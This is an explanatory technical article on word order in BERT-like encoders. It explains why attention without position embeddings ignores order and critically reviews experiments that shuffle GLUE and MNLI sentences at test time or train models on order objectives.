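# Word order and layer reinitialisation in BERT-like models: what insensitivity shows about learned representations

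## How BERT represents word order, and what an insensitivity test can show

BERT, released by Google researchers in 2018, is a neural network that turns text into vectors, lists of numbers that a simple classifier can use to predict a label. Two later findings about BERT and its close relatives puzzled researchers. After training on a task such as judging film reviews, these models often keep most of their accuracy when an experimenter shuffles the words of each sentence. They also often keep most of it when the experimenter overwrites some of the network's layers with random numbers before that training starts. Both findings bear on how much these models learn about word order, how much of that they use, and how much the tasks require.

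Most of the experiments date from 2019 to 2022 and concern encoder models, which read a whole text at once and give every word a vector that depends on its context. Models that generate text usually read from left to right, and this difference matters a good deal for word order.

### From tokens to a label

BERT first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a vocabulary of 30,000. A special marker opens every input, and another separates the two sentences when the input is a pair. In BERT-base, the smaller of the two main versions, each token enters the network as a vector of 768 numbers. Devlin, Chang and colleagues explain in *BERT* (2018) that this vector is the sum of three parts: one for the token itself, one for the sentence it belongs to, and one, the position embedding, for its place in the text. BERT learns a separate position embedding for each place, just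 as it learns its other weights.

The vectors then pass through twelve layers of the transformer, which *Attention Is All You Need* introduced (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017). Each layer starts with self-attention, which gives every token a weighted average of information from all the tokens in the text. To find the weights, the layer derives a "query" and a "key" from each vector and takes the dot product of each token's query with every token's key. A softmax function turns the results into positive weights that sum to one. BERT-base runs twelve such computations in parallel in each layer. A feed-forward network then transforms each token's vector separately.

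Both steps have a residual connection, which means the layer adds the result of each step to the incoming vector instead of replacing it. This matters for position because BERT adds the position embeddings only once, at the bottom, and the upper layers receive them only indirectly, as Dufter, Schmitt and Schütze (2021) point out in their survey *Position Information in Transformers*. It also matters for the experiments with random layers, because the incoming vector can still pass around a random layer.

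Pretraining sets BERT's weights, mainly through masked language modelling, in which the model predicts hidden words from the words around them. The procedure picks 15% of the tokens at random. If it picks "hairy" in "my dog is hairy", it replaces the word with a mask marker 80% of the time, replaces it with a random word 10% of the time ("my dog is apple"), and leaves it unchanged 10% of the time. The model has to predict "hairy" in every case, and because it cannot tell which words are genuine, it has to form a useful vector for every token. Devlin and colleagues pretrained BERT on 3.3 billion words of books and Wikipedia, using this task together with a second one, judging whether two passages follow each other in the source.

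RoBERTa, the other model in most of these studies, keeps BERT's architecture but changes the training. Its developers, Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019), concluded that BERT was "significantly undertrained". They trained RoBERTa for longer on about ten times as much text (160GB against 16GB), drew a new random mask each time a sentence came up, and dropped the passage-pair task after finding that the task did not help.

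Fine-tuning adapts the pretrained network to one task using labelled examples. It adds only a classification layer, which reads the final vector of the opening marker and outputs a score for each label. For a task with three labels, this layer has 3 × 768 = 2,304 weights, compared with the 110 million already in BERT-base. Fine-tuning adjusts all the pretrained weights as well as the new ones, typically over three passes through the examples, so the final network may differ from the pretrained one.

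### Attention without position embeddings is order-blind

Put the token vectors of a sentence into a matrix $X$, one row per token. Self-attention is then

$$\mathrm{Attn}(X) = \mathrm{softmax}(S)\,XW_v, \qquad S = \frac{XW_q(XW_k)^\top}{\sqrt{d}}$$

where $W_q$, $W_k$ and $W_v$ are learned matrices and $d$ is a fixed scaling number. Let $P$ be a matrix that reorders the rows. Feeding in $PX$ turns the scores into $PSP^\top$: the same numbers, with rows and columns rearranged. Softmax treats each row separately, so it leaves the rearrangement alone, and since $P^\top P$ is the identity,

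$$\mathrm{Attn}(PX) = P\,\mathrm{softmax}(S)\,P^\top P\,XW_v = P\,\mathrm{Attn}(X).$$

Reordering the words before attention gives the same vectors as reordering them afterwards.

Take "dog bites man", and suppose that the row for "dog" puts weight 0.2 on "dog", 0.5 on "bites" and 0.3 on "man" (the numbers are invented). In "man bites dog" the weights for "dog" are 0.3 on "man", 0.5 on "bites" and 0.2 on "dog". The sum is the same, and "dog" ends up with an identical vector whether it bites or gets bitten. The feed-forward step and the residual connections work on one token at a time and cannot restore the difference. *On the Geometry of Positional Encodings in Transformers* (2026) carries the argument through the whole stack by induction: if a layer's input is only a reordering, so is its output. The opening marker stays where it is when the words move, so its final vector does not change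 at all, and the classifier must give both sentences the same label. Without position embeddings, then, BERT is a bag-of-words model, one whose output depends only on which words occur. (For a sentence pair it is two bags, because the sentence embeddings still tell the halves apart.)

Position embeddings break the symmetry. Ignoring the opening marker, "dog" now enters as dog + p₁ in the first sentence and as dog + p₃ in the second. The score between "dog" and "bites" expands into four terms: word with word, word with position, position with word, and position with position. "Bites" stands second in both sentences, so the two terms that involve the word "dog" stay the same, while the two that involve its position change. The architecture does not force those position terms to be large, and training may give them a great deal of influence or very little, so BERT's use of word order has to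 be measured.

Unlike BERT, a left-to-right model lets each token draw only on itself and the tokens before it, so "man" can draw on two earlier words in "dog bites man" but none in "man bites dog". *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (2025) notes that such models can train successfully without position embeddings, and that a model with BERT's kind of attention could not.

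### The GLUE tasks

Most of the experiments measure accuracy on GLUE, a collection of nine English tasks that Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) assembled from existing datasets. Only eight are relevant here. The ninth, a tiny set of pronoun puzzles, has known defects, and Devlin and colleagues left it out of their averages.

| Task | What the model has to decide | Training examples |
|---|---|---|
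| CoLA | whether a sentence is acceptable English | 8,500 |
| SST-2 | whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative | 67,000 |
| QQP | whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same | 364,000 |
| MRPC | whether two sentences from the news mean the same | 3,700 |
| STS-B | how similar two sentences are, on a scale from 1 to 5 | 7,000 |
| QNLI | whether a sentence from Wikipedia answers a question | 105,000 |
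| RTE | whether one text entails another | 2,500 |
| MNLI | whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open | 393,000 |

QNLI, RTE and MNLI are forms of natural language inference (NLI), the task of working out what follows from a sentence.

Most of the tasks are scored by accuracy, and what counts as good accuracy depends on the task. Random guessing gets a third of MNLI right and half of SST-2. In MRPC, 68% of the pairs are paraphrases, so a model that falls to 70% after shuffling does little better than one that always answers "paraphrase". In QQP, always choosing the more common answer gets 63%. STS-B is scored by correlation with human ratings, and CoLA by the Matthews correlation, which is 0 for uninformed guessing and 1 for perfect answers. CoLA is also the only one of the eight tasks that directly tests the form of a sentence. The others test meaning, much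 of which a model may be able to infer from the words alone.

### Probes and minimal pairs

GLUE scores describe a finished classifier. Two other methods look at the encoder itself.

A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's frozen vectors to predict some linguistic property. If it succeeds, the vectors contain that property in a form the probe can use. *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)* (Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues, 2022) trains a probe to tell which of two words came first in a sentence, given only their vectors. With 2,000 training examples, the probe was right 81.5% of the time on an ordinary RoBERTa and 50.4% of the time on a RoBERTa pretrained without position embeddings, where the algebra implies it can do no better than chance.

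The weakness of probing is that the probe itself learns, so a good score may come partly from the probe's own training or from cues that have little to do with the property in question. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews such problems. A probe's score therefore needs a baseline for comparison.

A minimal-pair test doesn't need the extra training. It takes two sentences that differ in one small way, one grammatical and one not, and checks whether the model gives the grammatical one a higher probability. *BLiMP* (2019) contains 67 sets of 1,000 pairs for English. *Assessing BERT's Syntactic Abilities* (Goldberg, 2019) adapts the idea to BERT by masking the verb, as in "the game that the guard hates ___ bad", and comparing the model's scores for "is" and "are".

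A bag-of-words model cannot solve some items of this kind. "The game that the guards hate ___ bad" needs "is", and "the guards that hate the game ___ bad" needs "are", yet the two contain the same words. Goldberg expected a network built only on attention to do badly, but BERT-base chose the right verb form in about 97% of Wikipedia sentences where nouns of the wrong number stood between subject and verb. Its accuracy was still 83% when random words of the same grammatical type replaced the content words, which makes it hard to explain the result by remembered phrases.

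### The pipeline claim and the two findings against it

Results like these supported the appealing idea that BERT's layers reproduce the pipeline used in older language software. In that pipeline, one program labelled parts of speech, the next parsed the sentence, and later ones found names, worked out who did what to whom (semantic roles), and linked pronouns to the things they refer to (coreference). Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) argued for this idea in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*. They froze the network and trained probes for eight labelling tasks, starting with only the input vectors and adding one layer at a time, and recorded where the score improved. Part-of-speech information came earliest, then constituents and grammatical dependencies, then semantic roles, then coreference. Syntactic information was concentrated in a few layers, while the more semantic properties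 were spread across most of the network.

In one of the datasets, the probes also predicted 89% of the part-of-speech labels correctly from word identity alone, using the input vectors, which carry no context from other words.

Wu, Liu and Potts (2022) cite two earlier findings in the introduction to *Identifying the Limits of Cross-Domain Knowledge Transfer for Pretrained Models*. Tamkin and colleagues found that BERT's GLUE scores drop only marginally when some layers start fine-tuning from random weights, and several other groups found that BERT-like models are largely insensitive to changes in word order. Neither result would be expected if the scores came from a pipeline, because a parser for English needs word order and a pipeline with a missing stage should fail at the later stages. In *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021) concluded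 instead that the models succeed mostly because they capture rich, high-order information about which words tend to occur together.

Tenney and colleagues measured what a probe can extract from BERT's vectors, and warned that finding a pattern "does not tell us how it is used". The shuffling experiments measure how much a task score depends on word order. Both results can hold, because BERT could encode a parse of every sentence and still classify film reviews by their adjectives.

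### What an unchanged score can mean

Suppose a model scores 90% on a task with normal sentences and 88% with shuffled ones. One explanation is that it learned nothing about order, because pretraining left the position terms in attention with little influence. Goldberg's results make this hard to believe of ordinary BERT, at least as a general claim, but it is plausible for models pretrained on shuffled text.

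A more plausible explanation for ordinary BERT is that the encoder represents word order but the classifier does not use it. For example, an inference task might pair the premise "the dog bit the man" with the hypothesis "the man bit the dog". A classifier that relies on word overlap will wrongly answer "entails", even if the encoder has recorded which noun is the subject and which is the object. If the test set contains few such pairs, these errors will barely lower the score.

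A third possibility is that the task itself does not need word order. Words such as "dull", "lifeless" and "waste" reveal the sentiment of most film reviews in any order, so even a perfect reader would lose little from shuffling them. Ravishankar and colleagues point out that models can solve several GLUE tasks using shortcuts and dataset artefacts, so insensitivity there is unsurprising. This case is easily confused with that of the careless classifier, but a better model would fix the classifier, whereas only a harder test would expose a task that never needed order.

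A model may also be able to infer word order from the words themselves. Given "bites", "man" and "dog" in no particular order, most people would guess, usually correctly, that the dog did the biting. A model with the same expectations can correctly interpret a shuffled sentence without its original order. Sinha and colleagues take seriously the possibility that human understanding, too, depends less on sentence structure than linguists have assumed and more on the structure of the world. The guess fails on "man bites dog", so sentences that describe unlikely events are the natural way to test how far such expectations can replace word order.

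Finally, fine-tuning may have supplied what was missing. It changes every weight, and the model can learn much more from MNLI's 393,000 examples than from RTE's 2,500. Several of these explanations can apply to a single score.

Which explanations remain open depends on when the experimenter shuffles the words. If only the test sentences are shuffled, the model has been trained on normal English throughout, so fine-tuning cannot have compensated for the lost order. If its predictions stay the same, the fine-tuned classifier does not depend much on order for those examples, though the encoder may still represent it. A drop in the score is harder to interpret, because shuffled text is also unfamiliar, and that alone may cause errors.

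Shuffling the fine-tuning sentences removes that strangeness and tests whether the model can learn the task from labelled examples without their word order. The pretrained weights still come from normal text, so the model may use knowledge of word order from pretraining, particularly if the test sentences are in normal order.

Shuffling the pretraining text is the most far-reaching of these interventions. If a model pretrained this way does well after fine-tuning on normal sentences, its score cannot come from syntax learned from billions of words in their proper order. Either the task needed little word order information or the model learned it during fine-tuning, and distinguishing the two requires a further experiment, such as shuffling the fine-tuning sentences too. Reinitialising layers before fine-tuning on normal sentences raises the same difficulty, because a good score may mean that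 the lost weights were unnecessary or that the model replaced them.

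## Shuffling one sentence at test time across the GLUE tasks

The simplest way to test whether a fine-tuned classifier uses word order is to shuffle only the test sentences. *Out of Order* (Pham, Bui and colleagues, 2020) did this on seven GLUE tasks with the base versions of BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, a BERT variant whose layers share one set of weights. On five of the tasks (RTE, QQP, MRPC, SST-2 and QNLI), 75% to 90% of the originally correct answers stayed correct after shuffling. CoLA gave a very different result. This measure does not apply to the seventh task, STS-B, because its answers are ratings.

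### The test and its score

Pham and colleagues fine-tuned each encoder on normal text for three epochs. They then cut one sentence of each test example into single words, pairs or groups of three (1-, 2- or 3-grams) and shuffled the pieces, leaving the final punctuation mark in place. Shuffling single words turned the Quora question "How can smoking marijuana give you lung cancer?" into "marijuana can cancer How you smoking give lung?" In a separate test they swapped two random nouns, which usually keeps the grammar but changes the meaning, as in "How can smoking cancer give you lung marijuana?"

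In CoLA and SST-2, the shuffled sentence is the whole input. In the pair tasks, Pham and colleagues shuffled the first sentence in QQP, MRPC and STS-B, the hypothesis in RTE and the question in QNLI, and left the other text in its normal order.

For the six tasks with two labels, they also dropped inputs in which the text to be shuffled had several sentences, or three tokens or fewer. They then dropped every example the classifier got wrong, and removed random examples from the larger class until both labels were equally common. Every classifier therefore starts at exactly 100% accuracy, and random guessing gives 50%.

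This allows a single score for word-order sensitivity,

$$s = \frac{100 - p}{100 - b}$$

where $p$ is the accuracy on the shuffled examples and $b$ is the guessing rate, both in percent. The score is 0 if shuffling never overturns a right answer and 1 if accuracy falls to guessing. For QNLI, $p = 89.42$ and $b = 50$, so $s = 10.58/50 = 0.21$. For CoLA, $p = 50.69$ and $s = 49.31/50 = 0.99$.

### Results

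The table shows the percentage of right answers that stayed right, averaged over the three models and ten random shuffles. The last column gives the sensitivity score for single words.

| Task | 1-grams | 2-grams | 3-grams | Two nouns swapped | $s$ (1-grams) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 50.69 | 53.98 | 56.36 | 71.75 | 0.99 |
| RTE | 75.69 | 81.89 | 85.18 | 85.86 | 0.49 |
| QQP | 83.19 | 88.02 | 89.04 | 86.90 | 0.34 |
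| MRPC | 83.89 | 87.10 | 89.38 | 96.51 | 0.32 |
| SST-2 | 84.04 | 88.35 | 90.56 | 97.78 | 0.32 |
| QNLI | 89.42 | 93.85 | 95.32 | 94.31 | 0.21 |

On CoLA, the classifiers labelled almost every shuffled sentence unacceptable, with a mean confidence of 0.95, and for most of these sentences that label is correct. Accuracy is 50% only because the scoring keeps the original labels, and half of the sentences were acceptable before the shuffle. So the same encoders that seem insensitive to word order in film reviews do detect scrambled order when the task depends on it. This counts strongly against the idea that they learned nothing about order in pretraining.

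The classifiers' mean confidence fell by only about two points on the other five tasks after the shuffle. RoBERTa-large, which has twice as many layers, was within four points of the three-model average on every two-label task.

Most of the selection did not apply to STS-B, because a rating cannot be right or wrong, and Pham and colleagues kept 1,498 of its 1,500 pairs. When they shuffled the first sentence of each pair, the Spearman correlation with human ratings (multiplied by 100) fell from 89.67 to 87.80. Spearman correlation depends only on ranks, so it would not change if the model lowered all its ratings together, but the distribution of ratings also hardly changed. The correlation fell more for RoBERTa-large, from 90.43 to 85.47.

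The tasks rank roughly as one would expect if order matters only where the words alone leave something unclear. *When does word order matter and when doesn't it?* (Chen, O'Donnell and Reddy, 2024) tested this idea by estimating how much information a scrambled sentence retains about the original. Predictions were more consistent when the scrambled sentence retained more information. On SST-2 they almost always stayed the same however much was retained, while on RTE consistency was close to random for the sentences whose order was hardest to recover.

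### What counts as a mistake on a shuffled sentence

Pham and colleagues think that a system with real understanding should either reject a shuffled sentence, by choosing a label such as "not duplicate", or do no better than guessing. This is debatable, because someone who reads the scrambled question about marijuana will probably work out what it asks, and can then reasonably call it a duplicate of a similar question. The paper itself cites studies in which human readers tolerate scrambled word order.

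The noun swaps are a better test in principle, since they often produce a well-formed sentence with a different meaning. One QNLI question asks how long Phillips managed the Apollo missions. When the swap turned this into "How long did Apollo manage the Phillips missions?", a RoBERTa classifier still wrongly predicted, with a confidence of 0.99, that the sentence about Phillips running Apollo answered it. But nobody relabelled the examples after the swap, and many of the original labels are still correct. Swapping two nouns in a film review rarely changes its sentiment, so the 97.78% on SST-2 is not concerning. It is also hard to say what a perfect reader would score on QQP, because half the original pairs were not duplicates and a swap would turn hardly any of them into duplicates.

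### How the selection of examples affects the headline

The range of 75% to 90% is the share of originally correct answers that stayed the same after shuffling, not the accuracy on shuffled GLUE. To approximate that accuracy, Pham and colleagues multiplied the average accuracy on the five tasks, 86.35%, by the lowest such share, 75%. They concluded that at least 65% of the labels can be predicted with one sentence shuffled.

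This estimate is cautious as an average, because it applies RTE's survival rate to every task and does not count wrong answers that shuffling happens to correct, but it does not hold for every task. The first two columns of figures below repeat the calculation for each task from the paper's numbers, and the third shows what a classifier would score by always choosing the more common label. The last column comes from a different experiment, in *On the utility of enhancing BERT syntactic bias with Token Reordering Pretraining*, where El Mesbahi, Mahmud and colleagues (2023) pretrained their own BERT-base model and shuffled GLUE test examples without first removing those the model had got wrong.

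| Task | Accuracy on normal text | Multiplied by share that survived | Always the more common label | Shuffled test set, El Mesbahi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 69.6 | 52.6 | 52.7 | 52.6 |
| MRPC | 86.9 | 72.9 | 68.4 | 66.5 (F1) |
| QQP | 90.7 | 75.5 | 63.2 | 83.1 |
| SST-2 | 92.7 | 77.9 | 50.9 | 81.4 |
| QNLI | 91.9 | 82.2 | 50.5 | 81.3 |

On RTE, the "75%" that survived shuffling shows no skill, because a model that always answered "entailment" would do as well. The MRPC result looks almost as weak. El Mesbahi and colleagues measured it by F1, which combines missed paraphrases and false alarms. The score fell from 84.5 to 66.5, whereas always answering "paraphrase" would give about 81, so their model must have rejected many true paraphrases after the shuffle. The original claim holds up well for QNLI, SST-2 and QQP, because unfiltered accuracy there is far above guessing.

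The correctness filter also biases the sample towards examples that the classifier can solve from the words alone. A classifier that ignores word order will tend to misclassify examples that need it, such as a pair of sentences with the same words in different roles, and the filter removes these examples before shuffling. The shuffling results are therefore a fair description of how the classifier reaches its correct answers, but weaker evidence about whether the task needs word order.

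Balancing the classes matters most where the labels are uneven. In CoLA, 721 of the 1,043 sentences are acceptable, so a classifier that calls every shuffled sentence unacceptable would get only 31% on the whole set but gets 50% on the balanced selection. Balancing also makes some of the samples small. RoBERTa's selection for RTE has 144 examples, so each one changes the accuracy on a shuffle by 0.7 percentage points. The length rule matters much less, and on SST-2 it removed two of the 872 sentences.

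In the sentence-pair tasks, shuffling only one sentence leaves the other's word order intact. If the intact sentence is a near-paraphrase of the shuffled one, it contains most of the information needed to restore the original order. SST-2 has no second sentence, so its 84% does not depend on this cue.

### Keywords and matching words

If the classifiers do not need word order, they must get their answers from the words themselves, and Pham and colleagues used LIME to find which ones. LIME hides random subsets of the words, records how the classifier's confidence changes, and gives each word a score between −1 and 1 for how much it supports the predicted label. They compared RoBERTa's LIME scores before and after the shuffle on 100 examples per task. The average size of the scores fell by 0.036 on CoLA and 0.019 on RTE, but changed by only 0.008 on the other four two-label tasks.

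They inferred that fine-tuning had made the word vectors much less dependent on context. That goes further than the evidence, because LIME measures how words affect the classifier's output, not what the vectors contain. The 100 examples also came only from those that RoBERTa got right in all five random shuffles (62.5% of the examples in RTE and 79.6% in QNLI), so it is not very surprising that word importance stayed stable as well.

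For SST-2, Pham and colleagues took the word with the highest LIME score in each of 523 such sentences and looked it up in a dictionary of positive and negative words, which contained 300 of them. All 174 sentences with a positive top word were positive reviews, and 119 of the 126 with a negative top word were negative reviews. From this, they estimated that a single word predicts the label of at least 60% of the sentences. Counting only the words found in the dictionary gives 293 of the 804 sentences in the selection, or 36%. The 60% estimate assumes that the top words missing from the dictionary are equally reliable. LIME also finds the top word by using a classifier that takes the whole sentence as input, so the word that contributes most to a correct "positive" will usually be a positive word. The finding supports the view that the classifier relies on strong words like "thrilling", but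 it doesn't show that one could classify the reviews by looking up one word in each.

In the pair tasks, a model can use a different shortcut and check whether the two texts share words. Pham and colleagues looked for this shortcut in RoBERTa's 144 attention heads (the twelve parallel attention computations in each of its twelve layers). They started with 1,776 QNLI questions that RoBERTa correctly classified as "entailment" through five shuffles. For each question, they found the three strongest attention links between question and answer in every head, then picked the head whose links joined the words with the most similar spellings, such as "manage" and "managed". In 1,453 cases, that head linked three matching pairs of words in both the shuffled and original questions. Only 15 heads were picked in these cases, and three of them accounted for 87%. The same three did most of the matching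 in QQP, RTE and MRPC too, probably because all four classifiers started from the same pretrained RoBERTa.

To test whether the heads matter, they set all 15 to zero. Accuracy on the 5,000 selected QNLI examples fell from 100% to 75.5%, compared with 97.0% after removing 15 random heads. This is good evidence that the heads matter, but two details make their role less clear. First, nine of the 15 are in the first three layers, where a random choice would put fewer than four on average, and damage there affects every later layer. Second, accuracy on true question–answer pairs fell only to about 91%, which implies about 65% on the false ones. If matching words simply served as evidence that a sentence answers the question, removing the heads should mostly have made the classifier miss true answers, but instead it accepted many false ones.

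### Training a model to care about order

Pham and colleagues then tried to make RoBERTa more sensitive to word order. Before fine-tuning it on a task, they fine-tuned it to tell that task's real sentences from copies with two random words swapped. It reached about 95% accuracy on held-out sentences. They then replaced the classification layer and fine-tuned on the real task as usual.

Sensitivity rose from 0.38 to 0.72 on RTE, from 0.18 to 0.35 on QNLI, and by similar factors on the other three tasks. Accuracy on normal text hardly changed. Averaged over five runs, it rose by one point on RTE, about three of the 277 test examples, and by 0.06 to 0.14 points on QQP, MRPC and QNLI, while it fell by 0.28 points on SST-2. These changes are too small to show that using word order improves accuracy on these tasks. The higher sensitivity may also just mean that the extra training taught the model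 to detect scrambled text, which now disrupts its predictions.

Others trained models on word order during pretraining. Wang, Bi and colleagues (2019), in *StructBERT*, added two objectives to masked language modelling: restoring the order of randomly chosen groups of three words, and a task about the order of sentences. Panda, Agrawal and colleagues (2021), in *Shuffled-token Detection for Refining Pre-trained RoBERTa*, continued RoBERTa's pretraining for up to 1,000 steps on a task called unjumbling, in which 15% of the words change places and the model must mark which ones. El Mesbahi and colleagues hid the position of half the tokens and trained BERT to find each token's right-hand neighbour. The table shows scores without and with training for order.

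| Training for order | CoLA | SST-2 | RTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped-word detection before fine-tuning (Pham and colleagues) | not tested | 94.5 → 94.2 | 72.2 → 73.2 |
| Restoring word triples (StructBERT, base size) | 81.7 → 85.8 (accuracy) | 92.7 → 92.9 | not tested |
| Unjumbling (Panda and colleagues) | 55.7 → 62.1 | 94.6 → 92.0 | 66.1 → 70.4 |
| Token reordering plus masked language modelling (El Mesbahi and colleagues) | 57.3 → 58.4 | 91.3 → 90.8 | 69.0 → 69.8 |

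Scores on CoLA, the grammar task, improve each time a model is trained to unjumble words. StructBERT's word objective added 4.1 points there, but at most 0.4 on SST-2, MNLI, QQP and two other tasks. The RTE gains are less certain, because Panda and colleagues got 66.1% from plain RoBERTa-base where Pham and colleagues got 72.2%, a bigger difference than unjumbling made.

StructBERT's much larger gain on RTE, 13 points over BERT-large, comes mostly from fine-tuning on another task first, though Pham and colleagues present it as a possible benefit of word order. Wang, Bi and colleagues fine-tuned StructBERT on MNLI before RTE, MRPC and STS-B, but did not do this for the BERT-large they compared it with. A BERT-large with a comparable intermediate stage reached 80.1% on RTE against StructBERT's 83.1%, which leaves three points to attribute to the two new objectives together.

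Shuffle detection is also not very reliable as the only pretraining task. Yamaguchi, Chrysostomou and colleagues (2021) pretrained BERT-base for five days with each of several objectives in *Frustratingly Simple Pretraining Alternatives to Masked Language Modeling*. Detecting shuffled words gave a GLUE average of 71.2, against 77.6 for masked language modelling, though it did slightly better than masked language modelling in two smaller models. When the model had to detect both shuffled words and random replacements, BERT-base reached 79.2. This gain is less impressive than it looks, because El Mesbahi and colleagues got 81.6 from masked language modelling alone, also in five days but with much larger batches.

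Order objectives seem more useful when labelled examples are scarce. With 128 training examples, token reordering plus masked language modelling scored 18.7 on CoLA, against 11.1 for masked language modelling alone. The advantage shrank to about one point on the full dataset, which suggests that fine-tuning can supply much of the same information when it has enough data.

El Mesbahi and colleagues also tested their models on shuffled GLUE. The model they pretrained only on token reordering averaged 67.3, against 65.2 for the one pretrained on masked language modelling. In Pham and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, training for order lowered scores on shuffled text. The results may differ because a model that has learned to detect scrambling treats shuffled text as defective, while one that has learned to reconstruct missing positions can partly repair it. A high score on shuffled text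 can therefore come from either ignoring word order or recovering it, which makes shuffled accuracy harder to interpret as a measure of what a model has learned.

### Newer tests of encoders

Recent tests tend to examine the encoder directly, without fine-tuning. In *A Typologically Grounded Evaluation Framework for Word Order and Morphology Sensitivity*, Feldman, Barak and Peng (2026) tested the multilingual encoders mBERT and XLM-R on the pretraining task itself. They masked one content word in each of about 300 sentences per language and had the models predict it. In English, a full shuffle reduced exact-match accuracy from 21.9% to 1.6% for mBERT and from 30.3% to 0.6% for XLM-R. Accuracy fell similarly in Russian, from 27.6% to 0.8% for mBERT, even though Russian marks grammatical roles on the words themselves and allows fairly free word order.

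This effect is much larger than the modest losses on GLUE, and it fits the CoLA result that the encoders use order heavily when the task depends on it. But the comparison is a little unfair, because the mask moves along with the other words and its neighbours in a scrambled sentence give little clue to what belongs there. Even a perfect reader would do badly. Feldman and colleagues also warn that the test may not predict how fine-tuned models behave.

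Other work compares a text's vectors before and after shuffling, usually by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way. *What Simple Readouts Miss in Continuous Language Diffusion* (2026) reports a similarity of 0.890 for BERT when blocks of eight words are shuffled and 0.724 when all the words are. RoBERTa's vectors, averaged over the text, change less. Jina AI, which makes text-embedding models, reports a similarity of 0.9295 between "Berlin is the capital of Germany" and "the Germany Berlin is capital of" for its jina-embeddings-v3 model. Such numbers are hard to interpret without knowing the model's similarity for two unrelated sentences.

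*On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders* (2025) avoids this problem by measuring how search rankings change. CLIP models match texts with images. Shuffling the words of a query changed the rankings less than cutting the query down to its nouns or keywords, as we would expect if the models mostly treated queries as bags of words.

None of these experiments fine-tunes a newer encoder on GLUE and then shuffles the test sentences, so they don't show whether Pham and colleagues' numbers would hold for ModernBERT, a 2024 successor to BERT. The ranking of the tasks probably would hold, since it depends largely on how well the words of a film review or a Quora question predict the label regardless of their order.

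## Natural language inference on meaningless sentences

Pham and colleagues did not test MNLI, the largest of the GLUE tasks. MNLI should be harder to solve without word order than judging film reviews or matching Quora questions, because whether one sentence follows from another often depends on who did what to whom. Two studies shuffled the words in MNLI sentences at test time, and the fine-tuned models still gave most of the same answers. Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2021), in *UnNatural Language Inference*, concluded that current models did not yet "know syntax" the way people do. Gupta, Kvernadze and Srikumar (2021), in *BERT & Family Eat Word Salad*, concluded that the models "force meaning" onto text that has none.

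### One hundred shuffles of each pair

Sinha and colleagues trained six models on normal MNLI pairs. RoBERTa-large, BART-large and DistilBERT (a compressed BERT) are pretrained transformers. The other three are older designs. InferSent and a BiLSTM are recurrent networks, which process a sentence one word at a time, and a ConvNet combines words in small moving windows.

They then shuffled both the premise and the hypothesis of each test pair 100 times, never leaving a word in its original position. A five-word sentence has only 44 such rearrangements, so they dropped pairs in which either sentence had fewer than six tokens. This left 6,655 of the 9,815 pairs in MNLI's main development set. In one pair, the premise "He and his associates weren't operating at the level of metaphor" became "his at and metaphor the of were He operating associates n't level". The hypothesis, also shuffled, was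 the same statement without the negation. RoBERTa-large still answered "contradiction", and the stray "n't" could plausibly be enough to produce that answer.

A model accepts a shuffle if it gives the shuffled pair the correct label of the original pair. For a pair with premise $p$, hypothesis $h$ and correct label $y$, the share of accepted shuffles is

$$a = \frac{1}{100}\sum_{j=1}^{100} \mathbf{1}\left[M(\hat p_j, \hat h_j) = y\right]$$

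where $M$ is the model and $\hat p_j, \hat h_j$ are the $j$-th shuffled versions. Four measures summarise these shares:

- $\Omega_{\max}$ is the fraction of pairs with at least one accepted shuffle.
- $\Omega_{\text{rand}}$ is the fraction of pairs with more than a third accepted.
- $P^c$ is the mean of $a$ over the pairs that the model got right in normal order.
- $P^f$ is the mean of $a$ over the pairs that it got wrong in normal order, leaving out those with no accepted shuffle.

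The table gives the results on MNLI. The last two rows are for imaginary models with the same accuracy as RoBERTa-large on normal text. One guesses at random on shuffled text, and the other is a pure bag-of-words model.

| Model | Accuracy, normal text | $\Omega_{\max}$ | $\Omega_{\text{rand}}$ | $P^c$ | $P^f$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 0.906 | 0.987 | 0.794 | 0.707 | 0.383 |
| BART-large | 0.902 | 0.989 | 0.784 | 0.689 | 0.393 |
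| DistilBERT | 0.800 | 0.968 | 0.779 | 0.775 | 0.343 |
| InferSent | 0.658 | 0.904 | 0.712 | 0.842 | 0.359 |
| BiLSTM | 0.662 | 0.925 | 0.711 | 0.800 | 0.351 |
| ConvNet | 0.631 | 0.926 | 0.684 | 0.773 | 0.340 |
| Random guesses on shuffled text | 0.906 | 1.000 | 0.48 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Bag of words | 0.906 | 0.906 | 0.906 | 1 | 0 |

### What the 98.7% is worth

The headline result is that RoBERTa-large accepted at least one shuffle for 98.7% of the pairs. Sinha and colleagues present this as raising the state of the art from 90.5% to 98.7% just by reordering words. With 100 tries, though, almost anything passes this test. A program that picks one of three labels at random misses the correct one with probability 2/3, so the probability that it hits at least once is

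$$1 - \left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^{100} \approx 1 - 2.5 \times 10^{-18}.$$

Random guessing would already score 98.8% with eleven tries, so RoBERTa-large does slightly worse than chance on this measure. A footnote in the paper notes that the score approaches 1 as the number of shuffles grows, and the text adds that finding the successful shuffle requires knowing the correct label.

The same problem undermines the claim that reordering "drastically" improves generalisation to other datasets. On the first part of ANLI, whose examples people wrote to fool existing models, RoBERTa-large classified 45.6% of pairs correctly in normal order and accepted at least one shuffle for 89.7% of pairs. But it accepted only 39.2% of the shuffles of the pairs it had classified correctly, which is not much better than guessing.

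$P^c$ is much better evidence, because it doesn't grow with the number of shuffles. Guessing gives 0.333, and RoBERTa-large scored 0.707. On Pham and colleagues' sensitivity scale this is (1 − 0.707)/(1 − 0.333) = 0.44, between QQP (0.34) and RTE (0.49), although they shuffled only one sentence of each pair. $\Omega_{\text{rand}}$ is also useful evidence, since guessing would give about 0.48 and RoBERTa-large scored 0.794. The appendix reports that the models accepted all 100 shuffles for more than 10% of the pairs in MNLI and in SNLI, an older inference dataset, and that DistilBERT and InferSent did so for more than 25%, which would almost never happen by guessing.

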